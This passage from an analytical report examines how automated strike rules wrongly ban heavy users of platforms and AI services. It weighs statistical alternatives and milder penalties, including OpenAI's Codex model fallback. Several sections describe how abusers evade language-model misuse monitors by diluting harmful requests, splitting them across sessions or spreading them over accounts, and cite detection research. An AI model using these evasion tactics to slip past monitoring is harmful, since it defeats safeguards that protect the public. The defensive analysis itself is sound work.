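Google publishes appeal and reinstatement counts for YouTube videos but not for channels, although losing a channel harms a creator much more than losing a video. According to Google's *Appeals*, in the same quarter as the channel removals above, YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos, received appeals for 482,453 and reinstated 72,301, which is 15% of the appeals and 0.76% of the removals. Another 54,199,703 videos disappeared because YouTube had removed the whole channel. YouTube disclosed about 12 million channel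 terminations in 2025 but did not say how many it had overturned, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*.

Meta publishes one figure on how errors may vary between groups of users. Its automation overturn rate is the share of automatic actions it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta splits the rate for ordinary Facebook posts by language, and it ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with 10.7% for English and 23.1% for Italian.

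An Italian user may therefore be more exposed to a classifier's mistakes than a Slovenian one, but the same gap would appear if Italians complained more often or Italian-speaking reviewers were more lenient. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and calls the rate only a rough guide to accuracy.

### Improvements without a starting point

Google said in November 2025 that it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80% and was resolving 99% of appeals within 24 hours, according to PPC Land. It had suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, about three times as many as the year before.

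Google did not say how it identifies an incorrect suspension or how many there had been. If 10% of the 2024 suspensions were wrong, an 80% cut in errors would leave 784,000 wrongful suspensions a year at the same volume. If 0.1% were wrong, it would leave 7,840.

The word "incorrect" is also ambiguous. Keerat Sharma, the Google executive who announced the change, said legitimate advertisers lose their accounts either because Google got it wrong or because they unintentionally broke a policy. Google might count a suspension in the second group as correct even if the advertiser considers it a mistake. Google says the change included clearer policies, which could reduce accidental violations without making detection more accurate.

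*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar claim from a Meta spokesman, who said the company's newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Meta has not published a baseline for the 13% either, and did not say whether it applies to account bans or to moderation in general. Meta's estimate that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of posts does not supply the missing information, because it covers content and not accounts.

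In response to a wave of complaints in November 2025, YouTube staff spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that they upheld the vast majority of the channel terminations and overturned a handful.

That review is more informative than a percentage alone because staff re-examined actual cases. But YouTube chose the cases and checked its own decisions, and it didn't publish how many channels it reviewed or restored. People who complain in public also differ from others who lost a channel. They may be more confident of their innocence or have more to gain from attention.

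### Independent reviewers see few of the cases

People in the EU can also take a platform's decision to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts between June 2025, when it began accepting them, and March 2026. It decided fewer than 150 of them after seeing the content and overturned 35% of those, or about 50 suspensions.

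The centre could judge so few cases because platforms did not send it the content. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content or sent only the text of the user's profile.

If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions across all types of dispute, 72% of its total. These decisions don't show whether the user was right, because the centre received nothing to review. Counting them as errors would raise the share of decisions the centre overturned from 59% to 88%.

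The 35% is a poor estimate of how many suspensions are wrongful, because it covers only the small group of people who knew about the centre and thought a dispute worthwhile, and only the cases in which a platform managed to find the content. It is still useful because the reviewers do not work for the platform, and they found that about a third of the suspensions they could check broke the platform's own rules.

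Even if platforms cooperated fully, strike rules would go largely unexamined, because the centre asks for only the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Suppose a platform suspends a user after three strikes, and the first two were false positives. A reviewer who sees only the third, correct strike would uphold the suspension, although the user broke the rules once and was penalized for three violations. Some platforms have also argued that disputes about repeated sharing of possibly violating content are outside the law's scope, which the centre rejects.

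In one of its cases, a false positive did contribute to the loss of an account. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, and in May 2025 the centre received the content that had triggered the suspension. The centre found the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike. TikTok said it had done so.

### What individual complaints can prove

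Journalists have collected many reports of mistaken bans. In 2025, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans that they could not appeal or discuss with a person, according to MyJoyOnline. By July 2026, more than 60,000 users had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals, Constantin reported.

The complaint and petition counts don't show how often the bans are wrong. Facebook terminated more than 108 million accounts in the EU alone in six months, so 500 complaints to a broadcaster could mean that the system makes almost no mistakes, or that it makes many and most victims never contact a broadcaster. Some people who signed the petition may never have lost an account.

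A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure occurs, particularly when the company admits it. Meta mistakenly banned an influencer, restored his account, banned him again days later and then reinstated him. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes several channels that YouTube restored after their owners drew attention on social media. YouTube told the owner of one channel, which had more than 100,000 subscribers, that the ban "was a mistake on our end". In December 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "too many people get penalized unfairly", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

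Few of these cases seem to involve an account that collected several small errors. The owner of the channel with 100,000 subscribers lost it over a comment written from another account at age 13. Another YouTuber, with 350,000 subscribers, said an automated system had wrongly linked his channel to an unrelated banned one. The founder of a community group in the United States lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. In her case, a classifier might have been right about the content and wrong only about who posted it.

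Some errors had a single technical cause. In October 2024, a bug led YouTube to wrongly remove channels for spam. PhoneArena's *YouTube starts restoring accounts, playlists, and channels accidentally removed by a "bug"* quotes a support page on which YouTube said it had reinstated all of them. YouTube's published figures do not include the number of channels affected. When a company reverses a batch of errors without waiting for appeals, its overturn rate may not include those reversals.

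Chase Car, a YouTube channel about electric cars, is the closest case to accumulated false positives. Its owner says that an automated system stopped the channel from earning money, a human reviewer cleared it, and YouTube then terminated it for spam months later. If that account is right, automated checks produced similar results for the same channel twice, as one would expect if errors tend to affect the same people. An outside body found in the owner's favour, but YouTube had not acted on that finding by the time of the report.

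The documented cases show that wrongful bans happen, including to people with large followings, but they are weak evidence that accumulated small errors are a common cause. That cause may be rare, or it may be underreported because customers can rarely tell how many strikes their account had, and so don't know that three harmless requests led to the ban.

### The missing figures

None of the records in this section breaks down penalties by how much the account holder used the service. Anthropic gives one total for bans, and its separate *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. Meta breaks down its figures by policy, country and language. YouTube sorts channel removals by reason and removed videos by number of views, but view counts don't measure how much the uploader posts.

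Outside pressure has not targeted this gap either. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for the number of account restrictions by reason, region and country, but did not mention volume of use. Meta now considers that recommendation complete and points to its EU reports. The Board will soon have another opportunity, since Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the Board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

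An operator could test for compounding with data it already has. It would group accounts by how many requests its classifiers checked during one look-back window. For each group, it would count all the accounts and those it penalised for accumulated strikes, leaving out bans for region, payment or a single serious violation. Reviewers would then examine a random sample of the penalised accounts and record how many had broken no rule. From these numbers, the operator could calculate the chance that an innocent account in each group is penalised.

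Comparing the groups would show which of the earlier calculations is more accurate. If the risk of a wrongful penalty rose several hundredfold between accounts with 100 requests and accounts with 1,000, that would support the simple calculation in which every request has the same chance of a false positive. If it rose only slightly between those two groups and then sharply at 10,000 requests, the errors would probably be concentrated on a minority of customers. If it were the same at every level of use, small errors would not be adding up to bans at that company, perhaps because its reviewers catch them or its rules already allow for volume.

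The sample must come from all penalised accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. A random sample of 400 from each group would give the wrongful share to within about five percentage points. If a group contained only a few dozen penalised accounts, as the lightest one might, reviewers could examine all of them. They would need to read every request that led to a strike, ideally without knowing what the company had decided.

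Heavy users may also break more rules, because resellers and automated abusers send a lot of requests. The audit would account for this by separating innocent accounts from guilty ones. Rules that forbid volume itself need separate treatment, because a high count is part of the violation. For example, some of the YouTube terminations that staff upheld in November 2025 were for uploading low-value videos in bulk.

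A company could also run the test before anyone loses an account. Meta tries out new detection tools in a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and has people check the results. An operator could do the same with a proposed strike rule for several months while keeping the existing rule in force. It could then see which accounts would have reached the limit, including those whose owners would never have appealed.

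Platforms could publish bans, appeals and overturns for each level of use without any new review. If overturned bans per thousand accounts rose steeply with use, that would be some evidence that false positives add up to wrongful bans. But heavy users are probably more likely to appeal, which alone would make overturned bans more common among them. The appeal rate for each group would show how large that effect could be.

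## Counting rules that allow for heavy use

A three-strike rule doesn't account for the requests that passed, so it treats a heavy user's scattered false flags like an abuser's frequent flags. An operator can correct this by changing how it counts flags, without improving the classifier, but abusers can exploit each of these corrections.

### Counts, windows and points

A look-back window protects light users much better than a lifetime count does, but it barely helps the heaviest users. Large platforms still use simple counts. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), a paper on fighting abuse in social networks, describes YouTube's rule of three strikes in 90 days and a longer series of penalties at Facebook. Facebook restricts particular features for the second to sixth strikes, then blocks the user from posting for increasing periods. As the paper describes them, neither rule accounts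 for how much the user posts.

A window can also be measured in requests instead of days. For example, an operator could ban an account when three flags fall within any 100 consecutive requests. Flags that are far apart in a heavy user's traffic then don't count together, even if they occur on the same day. Over a year, this rule would ban 0.7% of innocent customers who send 1,000 requests a month and 6.6% of those who send 10,000. The risk still grows with use because, with more requests, three false flags are more likely to fall close together at some point.

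Another common idea is to weight flags by severity. Suppose that nine in ten false flags are mild and one in ten is severe, and that abusive accounts get mild flags on 3% of their requests and severe flags on 2%. A mild flag adds one point, a severe flag adds three, and the operator bans an account at six points. If points never expire, the rule bans 0.3% of innocent customers who send 100 requests a month and 67% of those who send 1,000. That is better than a plain lifetime count, but points still accumulate, so a heavy user eventually reaches any limit.

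Points also mix up how likely the customer is to be abusive with how much harm the abuse could do. In this example, a severe flag is 400 times as common on an abusive account as on an innocent one, and a mild flag is 67 times as common. A severe flag is therefore worth only about 1.4 mild ones as evidence of abuse, not three. An operator may still want to act sooner on a severe flag because the harm from waiting is greater, but it would then be acting on weaker evidence.

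### The share of requests flagged

Dividing a customer's flags by their requests removes most of the effect of heavy use. As traffic grows, an innocent customer's flagged share settles near 0.05% and an abusive customer's near 5%, so the two become easier to tell apart.

The flagged share is unreliable at the start, since a customer whose first request is flagged has a share of 100%. The operator therefore needs a minimum number of requests before the rule applies. If it bans accounts that have made at least 100 requests and have a flagged share of at least 3%, it bans about 20 innocent customers in a million, however much they use the service. With a minimum of only 20 requests, one flag among the first 33 would be enough for a ban, and the rule would ban about 16,500 innocent customers in a million. But with the higher minimum, the rule never bans an abuser who gets three answers blocked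 in the first ten requests and leaves before the hundredth.

### Weighing every request

A likelihood ratio avoids the need for a fixed minimum because it treats every request as evidence, including those that pass. It compares how often an event happens on abusive accounts with how often it happens on innocent ones:

factor for a flag = 5% / 0.05% = 100

factor for an unflagged request = 95% / 99.95% ≈ 0.95

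The operator starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a new account is abusive and multiplies them by the factor for each request. Each clean request lowers the odds only slightly, so it takes about 91 of them to cancel out one flag.

For a customer with three flags in 50 requests, the flags multiply the odds of abuse by 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. Each of the 47 clean requests multiplies the odds by about 0.95, for a combined factor of about 0.092 (using the unrounded value). The resulting likelihood ratio of about 92,000 turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 92 to 1, a probability of about 99% that the account is abusive.

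Another customer might have three flags in 1,000 requests. The flags again multiply the odds of abuse by one million, but the 997 clean requests multiply them by about 10⁻²². The combined likelihood ratio is about 10⁻¹⁶, so this customer is less likely to be abusive than a new customer with no record. A three-strike rule would ban this customer as well as the previous one.

The second figure implies far more certainty than is justified. It assumes that every abusive account is flagged on 5% of its requests, and that one flag doesn't change the chance of another. The test would wrongly favor innocence for an abuser flagged on 1% of requests, because that is below the rate of about 1.1% at which the evidence from flagged and clean requests balances.

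The operator still has to choose a limit on the likelihood ratio. A limit of 10,000 seems more reasonable for a ban than 1,000, because it raises the odds of abuse from about even to about 10 to 1. The table shows how many innocent accounts in a million each rule bans over a year at three levels of use, and what share of abusive accounts it catches within their first 100 requests.

| Rule | 100 requests a month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 a month | Abusive accounts caught |
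|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three flags, no expiry | 23,000 | 938,000 | Nearly all | 88% |
| Six severity points, no expiry | 2,700 | 669,000 | Nearly all | 77% |
| Three flags in one month | 640 | 318,000 | Nearly all | 88% |
| Three flags in 100 consecutive requests | 640 | 6,800 | 66,000 | 88% |
| 3% flagged, after at least 100 requests | 20 | 20 | 20 | 88% |
| Likelihood ratio of 10,000 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 85% |

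The last two rules catch about as many abusive accounts as a three-strike rule and almost remove the penalty for heavy use. They perform this well because, in the example, they use the correct flag rates and every innocent customer has the same flag rate.

### Watching an account for years

An operator that recalculates the likelihood ratio after every request risks a new mistake each time. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for wartime quality control. An inspector using it examines items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. This approach requires fewer items on average than any other test with the same error rates.

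Wald's test sets an upper and a lower limit on the likelihood ratio. If the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent account and a 5% chance of clearing an abusive one, the limits are about 950 and 0.05. An innocent customer normally reaches the lower limit after 59 clean requests, and the test ends.

That works for a batch of shells but not for an account, which stays open after the operator has cleared it. The operator could start a new test each time the last one ends, but the tests' small error rates would add up, just as those of individual requests do.

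E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 for processes that may go wrong at any time. In its likelihood-ratio form, the operator multiplies the running ratio as before but resets it to 1 whenever it would fall lower. An account that turns abusive after years of good behaviour therefore reaches the limit as quickly as a new one.

A rule that discards past good behaviour will eventually set off an alarm on every innocent account. With a limit of 1,000, two false flags within 47 requests are enough, which happens on average once in about 90,000 requests. A customer who sends 10,000 requests a month would be wrongly accused after about nine months on average. Raising the limit to 10,000 lengthens the average to over a million requests, or more than eight years at that volume. A service with many heavy users would still ban innocent customers regularly.

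If the operator never resets the ratio, it gets a much stronger guarantee from Ville's inequality. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville formulated the underlying idea in 1939 in terms of betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that an account is abusive. A flag multiplies the gambler's money by 100, and a clean request multiplies it by 0.95. If the account is innocent, the bet is fair, because the average factor is exactly 1:

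0.05% × 100 + 99.95% × 0.9505 = 1

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that someone who makes a series of fair bets has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money. Their chance of ever turning one dollar into 1,000 is likewise at most one in 1,000. The same bound applies to the likelihood ratio, which reaches 1,000 for at most 0.1% of innocent accounts, however long the operator watches them and however often it checks. With a threshold of 10,000, at most 0.01% of innocent accounts reach it.

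At the same limit of 1,000, every account is eventually accused under the chart, while about 0.03% of innocent accounts are ever accused under the ratio without resets. Nearly all those mistakes happen within the first 140 requests. After that, an innocent customer's ratio is usually so low that a few false flags can't raise it to the limit.

The actual rate of wrongful bans is 0.03%, below the permitted 0.1%, because the flag that triggers a ban usually pushes the ratio well past the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate this slack and use it to lower the limit. In the invented service, a limit of about 130 would keep wrongful bans just under 0.1%. The paper warns that a limit calculated for a fixed period may lose its guarantee if monitoring continues longer. The lower limit would also catch abusers sooner, but about half the accounts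 it banned would be innocent, so it would be a poor basis for bans, though it could be used to select accounts for review.

Researchers have begun to test such methods on language models, though for a narrower purpose. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares sequential tests with a simple threshold for spotting errors in mathematical reasoning and malicious or toxic conversations. The sequential tests learn from earlier examples how the warning signal behaves at each step. An operator would likewise need reliable data on how often its classifier flags abusive accounts. That data is hard to get because such accounts are rare and the operator knows about them mainly because the classifier caught them.

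### Diluted records and hijacked accounts

An abuser can exploit any rule that gives credit for harmless requests by sending more of them. In the invented service, an abuser could get below a 3% flagged share by adding three harmless requests for every four usual ones. Adding four harmless requests for each usual one would make the likelihood ratio fall over time. A short script can send the extra requests at little cost.

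In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that judge a user's history against dilution, in which an attacker hides harmful requests among harmless ones. A detector that read the most recent requests, fewer than 100, worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when many harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of its window. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, whatever their age, and had a language model judge them together. With the larger of two models, this raised AUROC, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a benign one, from 0.71 to 0.86. Dilution could still raise the false-positive rate of every detector they tried.

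Keeping only the most suspicious requests can also be unfair to heavy users. The researchers sampled histories of 10 to 400 requests. The 30 most suspicious of 400 requests are the top 7.5%, but the 30 most suspicious of 10,000 are the top 0.3%, and even an innocent customer's top 0.3% may look bad when read together. A fair judgment would have to account for how many requests the 30 came from.

The operator can counter dilution more directly by calculating three likelihood ratios for each account, assuming that abusers are flagged on 5%, 1% or 0.5% of requests, and averaging them. The average of several fair bets is also a fair bet, so Ville's guarantee still holds. An abuser who adds four harmless requests for each usual one would then reach a limit of 10,000 after 500 to 600 requests, including a little over 100 usual ones. Without dilution, the original ratio takes about 65 requests.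 To bring the flagged share down to 0.1%, the abuser would have to add about 98 harmless requests for each usual one, which would start to be expensive and conspicuous.

But the more sensitive test is also more likely to penalize innocent people with unusual work. With the original ratio, a customer is certain to reach the limit eventually if the classifier flags more than about 1.1% of their requests. With the average, the threshold is about 0.2%. Diluted abuse and an innocent customer's false positives can produce the same record, so the operator has to choose between catching the abuse and tolerating customers whom the classifier wrongly flags unusually often.

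A hijacked account causes a related problem, because the thief inherits the owner's good record. Suppose a customer has sent 10,000 harmless requests, five of them falsely flagged, before someone steals the password. If 5% of the thief's requests were flagged, the thief could send about 2,700 before the likelihood ratio reached 10,000, and almost 15,000 before the lifetime flagged share reached 3%. The cumulative-sum chart would raise an alarm after about 65 requests.

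As a compromise, the operator could start a new likelihood ratio each month. This gives up the lifetime guarantee but limits how much a thief can benefit from the account's earlier clean requests. In the invented service, wrongful bans would rise from about 18 per million innocent accounts over their lifetimes to about 210 per million each year. A thief who struck late in a busy month would still benefit from that month's clean requests. A shorter period would reduce that benefit, but each restart adds another chance of a false accusation.

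Another approach is to compare an account's recent behaviour with its past, but honest customers change their behaviour too. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested systems for detecting hijacked business accounts. The most complete system found 33 of 50 hijacked accounts but raised 41 false alarms, 32 of them because a legitimate business had changed its advertising material, language or target country. An earlier version raised 138 false alarms, 109 of them for the same reason. A conventional machine-learning method raised only 20 false alarms but found just 19 of the hijacked accounts.

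The study also separates abusive owners' accounts from accounts that someone else has taken over, and treats confusing the two as the error with the worst consequences. The full system made this mistake four times, and the earlier version made it ten times. An operator that detects a sudden change on an old account should therefore consider that the owner may be a victim.

### Innocent users with high flag rates

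Ville's guarantee protects innocent customers only if their false-positive rate is no higher than the operator assumed. It doesn't hold for customers such as toxicologists, whose flag rate may be near 4%. For them, the likelihood ratio grows on average with every request. An innocent customer with a 4% flag rate reaches a ratio of 10,000 after about 85 requests, almost as soon as an abuser does.

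If 1% of innocent customers had such a rate, the rule would wrongly ban about 10,000 people in a million, and only about 9% of its bans would be deserved. It would spare nearly all the ordinary heavy users whom a three-strike rule would ban, but almost none of the specialists. Even a customer with a less extreme false-positive rate of 0.5%, ten times the average, has up to a 6% chance of eventually reaching a ratio of 10,000, instead of at most 0.01%.

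One reply is to compare a customer with their peers. If the operator knows that the classifier flags 4% of honest toxicologists' requests and 5% of an abuser's, each flag on a toxicologist's account multiplies the odds of abuse by only 1.25. This makes innocent toxicologists as safe as anyone else, but it makes abusers among them harder to find. It would take about 7,600 requests from an abuser to multiply the odds by 10,000. If abusers were flagged on 9% of requests, because both their normal work and their misuse trigger flags, it would take about 400.

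Peer baselines also require the operator to know who its customers are. An abuser who claims to be a toxicologist would get a toxicologist's allowance unless the operator checks the claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a user's past interactions, other users' interactions and background information about the user as possible inputs for detecting misuse. It adds that an operator may not want to use all of them because of privacy concerns, cost and the friction of identity checks.

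A personal baseline does not depend on any claim about the customer's profession. The operator measures the customer's usual flag rate and reacts only when the rate rises above it. However, new customers have no usual rate, and if an abuser misuses the service from the first day, the baseline will include that misuse. Staff could review the requests used to set the baseline, which is feasible if only customers with high flag rates need a baseline.

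### Detectors that read a whole history

Newer detectors classify sessions or entire histories instead of counting flags on single requests. This can reduce the number of false flags, but the remaining ones still add up across sessions or histories.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals while the model works. The researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless agent traces, the records of an agent's work on a task. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Limiting errors per trace rather than per request keeps long traces from becoming riskier than short ones. But a developer who runs 60 agent tasks a month, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, has a 58% chance of getting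 at least three false flags that month.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a detector for attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and request them in separate sessions. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's answers in each session and marks which components the user has obtained. The marks are permanent, and the system flags the user once the marked components make up a chosen fraction of the list for any attack.

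On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. Magnet's recall and combined score imply a precision of about 95%. Adding harmless sessions barely affected any of the three detectors tested. When the researchers filled the history with copies of one suspicious session, recall fell from 59% to 43% for a detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

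This is good evidence that a permanent record resists dilution, but it doesn't show that such a record is safe for heavy users. The test set was balanced between attacks and harmless histories. If that means half were attacks, a precision of 95% implies that Magnet flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if one account in 1,000 were abusive, only about 2% of the accounts Magnet flagged would be abusive.

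Permanent marks have the same weakness as a lifetime count. Isak and Dressman say that harmless sessions add no marks, but this is true only if the model that reads them makes no mistakes. Suppose an attack has five components, the system flags a user who has three of them, and the model wrongly marks each component in 0.1% of harmless sessions. An innocent user then has a 0.7% chance of being flagged after 100 sessions and a 74% chance after 1,000. Letting marks expire would reduce this risk but would help a patient attacker.

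Few studies test heavy users directly. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on attempts to copy a model by questioning it at length, notes that a false-positive rate per query may understate the risk to heavy benign users. It therefore simulates several kinds of these users, such as a medical student who asks for many definitions. None of them triggered the defence, which acts only when the length, vocabulary and timing of a user's questions are all suspicious for a sustained period. A simulated student cramming for an exam came close to the limit of 0.6, with a 95th-percentile suspicion score of 0.57. The simulated users may also behave more regularly than real ones.

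An abuser can evade monitoring that considers each account separately by spreading activity over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that at modest false-positive rates a standard monitor caught only 20% of attacks spread over many accounts. Their own monitor groups similar requests from different users and has a language model examine a group when enough suspicion has built up. It detected attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. However, this method means that other people's requests can contribute to a decision about an innocent customer's account. A university class working on the same security exercise might look like a coordinated campaign, a mistake that judging each account only by its own record would avoid.

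### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

European law already requires some platforms to consider how much a user posts before suspending them. Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, online platforms must suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable period and after a warning. Before doing so, the platform has to assess each case individually and consider at least four things:

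- the absolute number of manifestly illegal items within a given time frame;
- their proportion of all the items the user provided in that time;
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences;
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

The proportion of bad items protects a prolific user with a few among thousands, while the absolute number protects someone whose only post was a mistake, making their proportion 100%. If the invented service required at least three flags and a flagged share of at least 3%, it would wrongly ban about 20 innocent accounts in a million at any level of use. It could also ban an abuser at the third flag without waiting for the hundredth request. The absolute number also justifies acting against an abuser who dilutes a large amount of illegal content with harmless posts.

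Article 23 sets no limits, so a platform may decide what number or proportion is too high. It must describe its policy in its terms and conditions and give examples of the circumstances it considers.

The article is much narrower than its list of factors suggests. Content is manifestly illegal only if a layperson can see that it is illegal without substantive analysis, which excludes most of the borderline cases that classifiers get wrong. The Act also lets platforms take other measures against violations of their own terms, and most of the strike rules described here enforce those terms. A platform that suspends someone for three breaches of its terms therefore doesn't have to calculate a proportion under Article 23. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt.

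Article 23 probably doesn't cover AI chatbots either, at least for now. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026), the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Article 23 is in a section that applies to online platforms, so ChatGPT's new status doesn't by itself bring OpenAI's account bans under it.

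The designation is also based on ChatGPT's search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If so, OpenAI might have to consider how its bans affect users' fundamental rights, but it would still have no specific duty to weigh flags against total use.

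The more general duty in Article 14 may matter more for AI companies. It requires providers of any intermediary service, not only online platforms, to apply the restrictions in their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". A customer who lost an account after three false flags in 10,000 requests could argue that a rule that doesn't count the other 9,997 is not proportionate. The customer would first have to show that the service is an intermediary service, which is uncertain for a model that writes its own answers.

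## Penalties that limit the damage of a mistake

Even with a better counting rule, some innocent people will reach the limit, especially specialists whose ordinary work looks suspicious. The operator can still decide how much a mistake costs them. The expected harm to an innocent customer depends on two quantities:

expected harm = chance of a wrongful penalty × cost of that penalty

### What each penalty costs

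Nobody publishes figures on how much a wrongful penalty harms a customer, but rough guesses are enough to compare the options. Suppose that, in the invented service, an innocent customer loses five minutes when the operator blocks a request and two minutes when a fallback model gives a weaker answer. The customer loses five hours if the operator removes one capability for a week, such as help with security tasks, and 20 hours if it suspends the whole account for a week. A permanent ban takes 200 hours because the customer has to rebuild their work elsewhere. The operator uses a block or a fallback at every flag and the other penalties only at the third flag in a month.

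| Response | 100 requests a month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fallback | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Block | 15 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| One capability withdrawn for a week | under 1 second | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Account suspended for a week | 1 second | 17 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| Permanent ban | 14 seconds | 2.9 hours | 175 hours |

A customer who sends 100 requests a month loses no more time on average under a three-strike ban than when flagged requests are blocked. A customer who sends 10,000 loses 420 times as much under the ban. The losses from a ban are also uneven. At 1,000 requests a month, 1.4% of innocent customers lose 200 hours each and the rest lose nothing.

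Milder penalties stop less abuse. If the operator of the invented service only blocks flagged requests, an abusive account that sends 1,000 requests a month gets about 13 harmful answers past the classifier each month. A ban at the third flag comes after an average of about 60 requests and 0.8 harmful answers. If the operator instead withdraws the abused capability for a week and then resets the count, an abuser who resumes at the same pace gets about 2.7 harmful answers a month.

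The one-week limit therefore achieves 84% of the ban's reduction in harmful answers with a fortieth of the expected harm to innocent customers. If abusers can easily open new accounts, the ban's advantage shrinks further. But if a single answer could help someone build a weapon, the remaining advantage might justify the ban.

### Flagged accounts and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI tried a mild penalty for whole accounts when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI reserved more sensitive security uses for vetted professionals in a new trusted access programme. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding agent Codex, explained that automated monitors would send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. Users whose accounts were affected could regain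 access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

According to the table, a mistaken fallback does very little harm. This one did more because it could outlast the flagged request and many users did not know about it. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice when it switched models, and OpenAI was still adding notices elsewhere.

On 12 February, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly slowed and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. According to a later message, the problem returned even for a user who had completed verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, another user complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out.

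These posts cannot show how many flags were wrong, but the log is good evidence that the model could change without a visible notice. A hidden fallback is worse than an announced one because the user may spend hours correcting a weaker model's code and cannot report a mistake they don't know about.

OpenAI acknowledged that verification might not suit everyone. It said it planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases" while it expanded the safeguards.

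### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI carried out part of this plan. By the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its monitor blocked individual high-risk responses, including advanced security help for users outside the trusted access programme. But OpenAI also kept its account penalties, which ranged from closer monitoring to a ban, and repeated them in July for GPT-5.6.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also introduced a penalty between the two levels. According to an OpenAI help page, an account that sent many potentially risky requests could face extra checks on all its requests, even ones unrelated to security or biology. Activity in Codex could trigger checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks delayed answers, and users who did not want to wait could choose a faster but less capable model. OpenAI said this control would not switch users to another model without telling them.

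This is much better for an innocent customer than the February system, because they keep the stronger model, see a notice and can decide whether to wait. The delays could still take up a lot of an agent's time. If each check took ten seconds, a developer whose agent makes 10,000 calls a month would lose about six and a half hours of the agent's time in one week.

The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. OpenAI did not publish the length of the period. If it were seven days and every new flag restarted it, the average duration would depend heavily on the customer's false-positive rate:

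| Innocent customer | False flags a month | Average duration |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 requests, 0.05% flagged | 0.5 | 7.4 days |
| 10,000 requests, 0.05% flagged | 5 | 13 days |
| 1,000 requests, 4% flagged | 40 | 23 years |

OpenAI's condition was a high volume of risky requests, so a single flag probably would not restart the period. The calculation still shows how a supposedly temporary penalty can become permanent for a specialist. To prevent this, an operator could set a maximum duration, after which staff must review the account or lift the checks.

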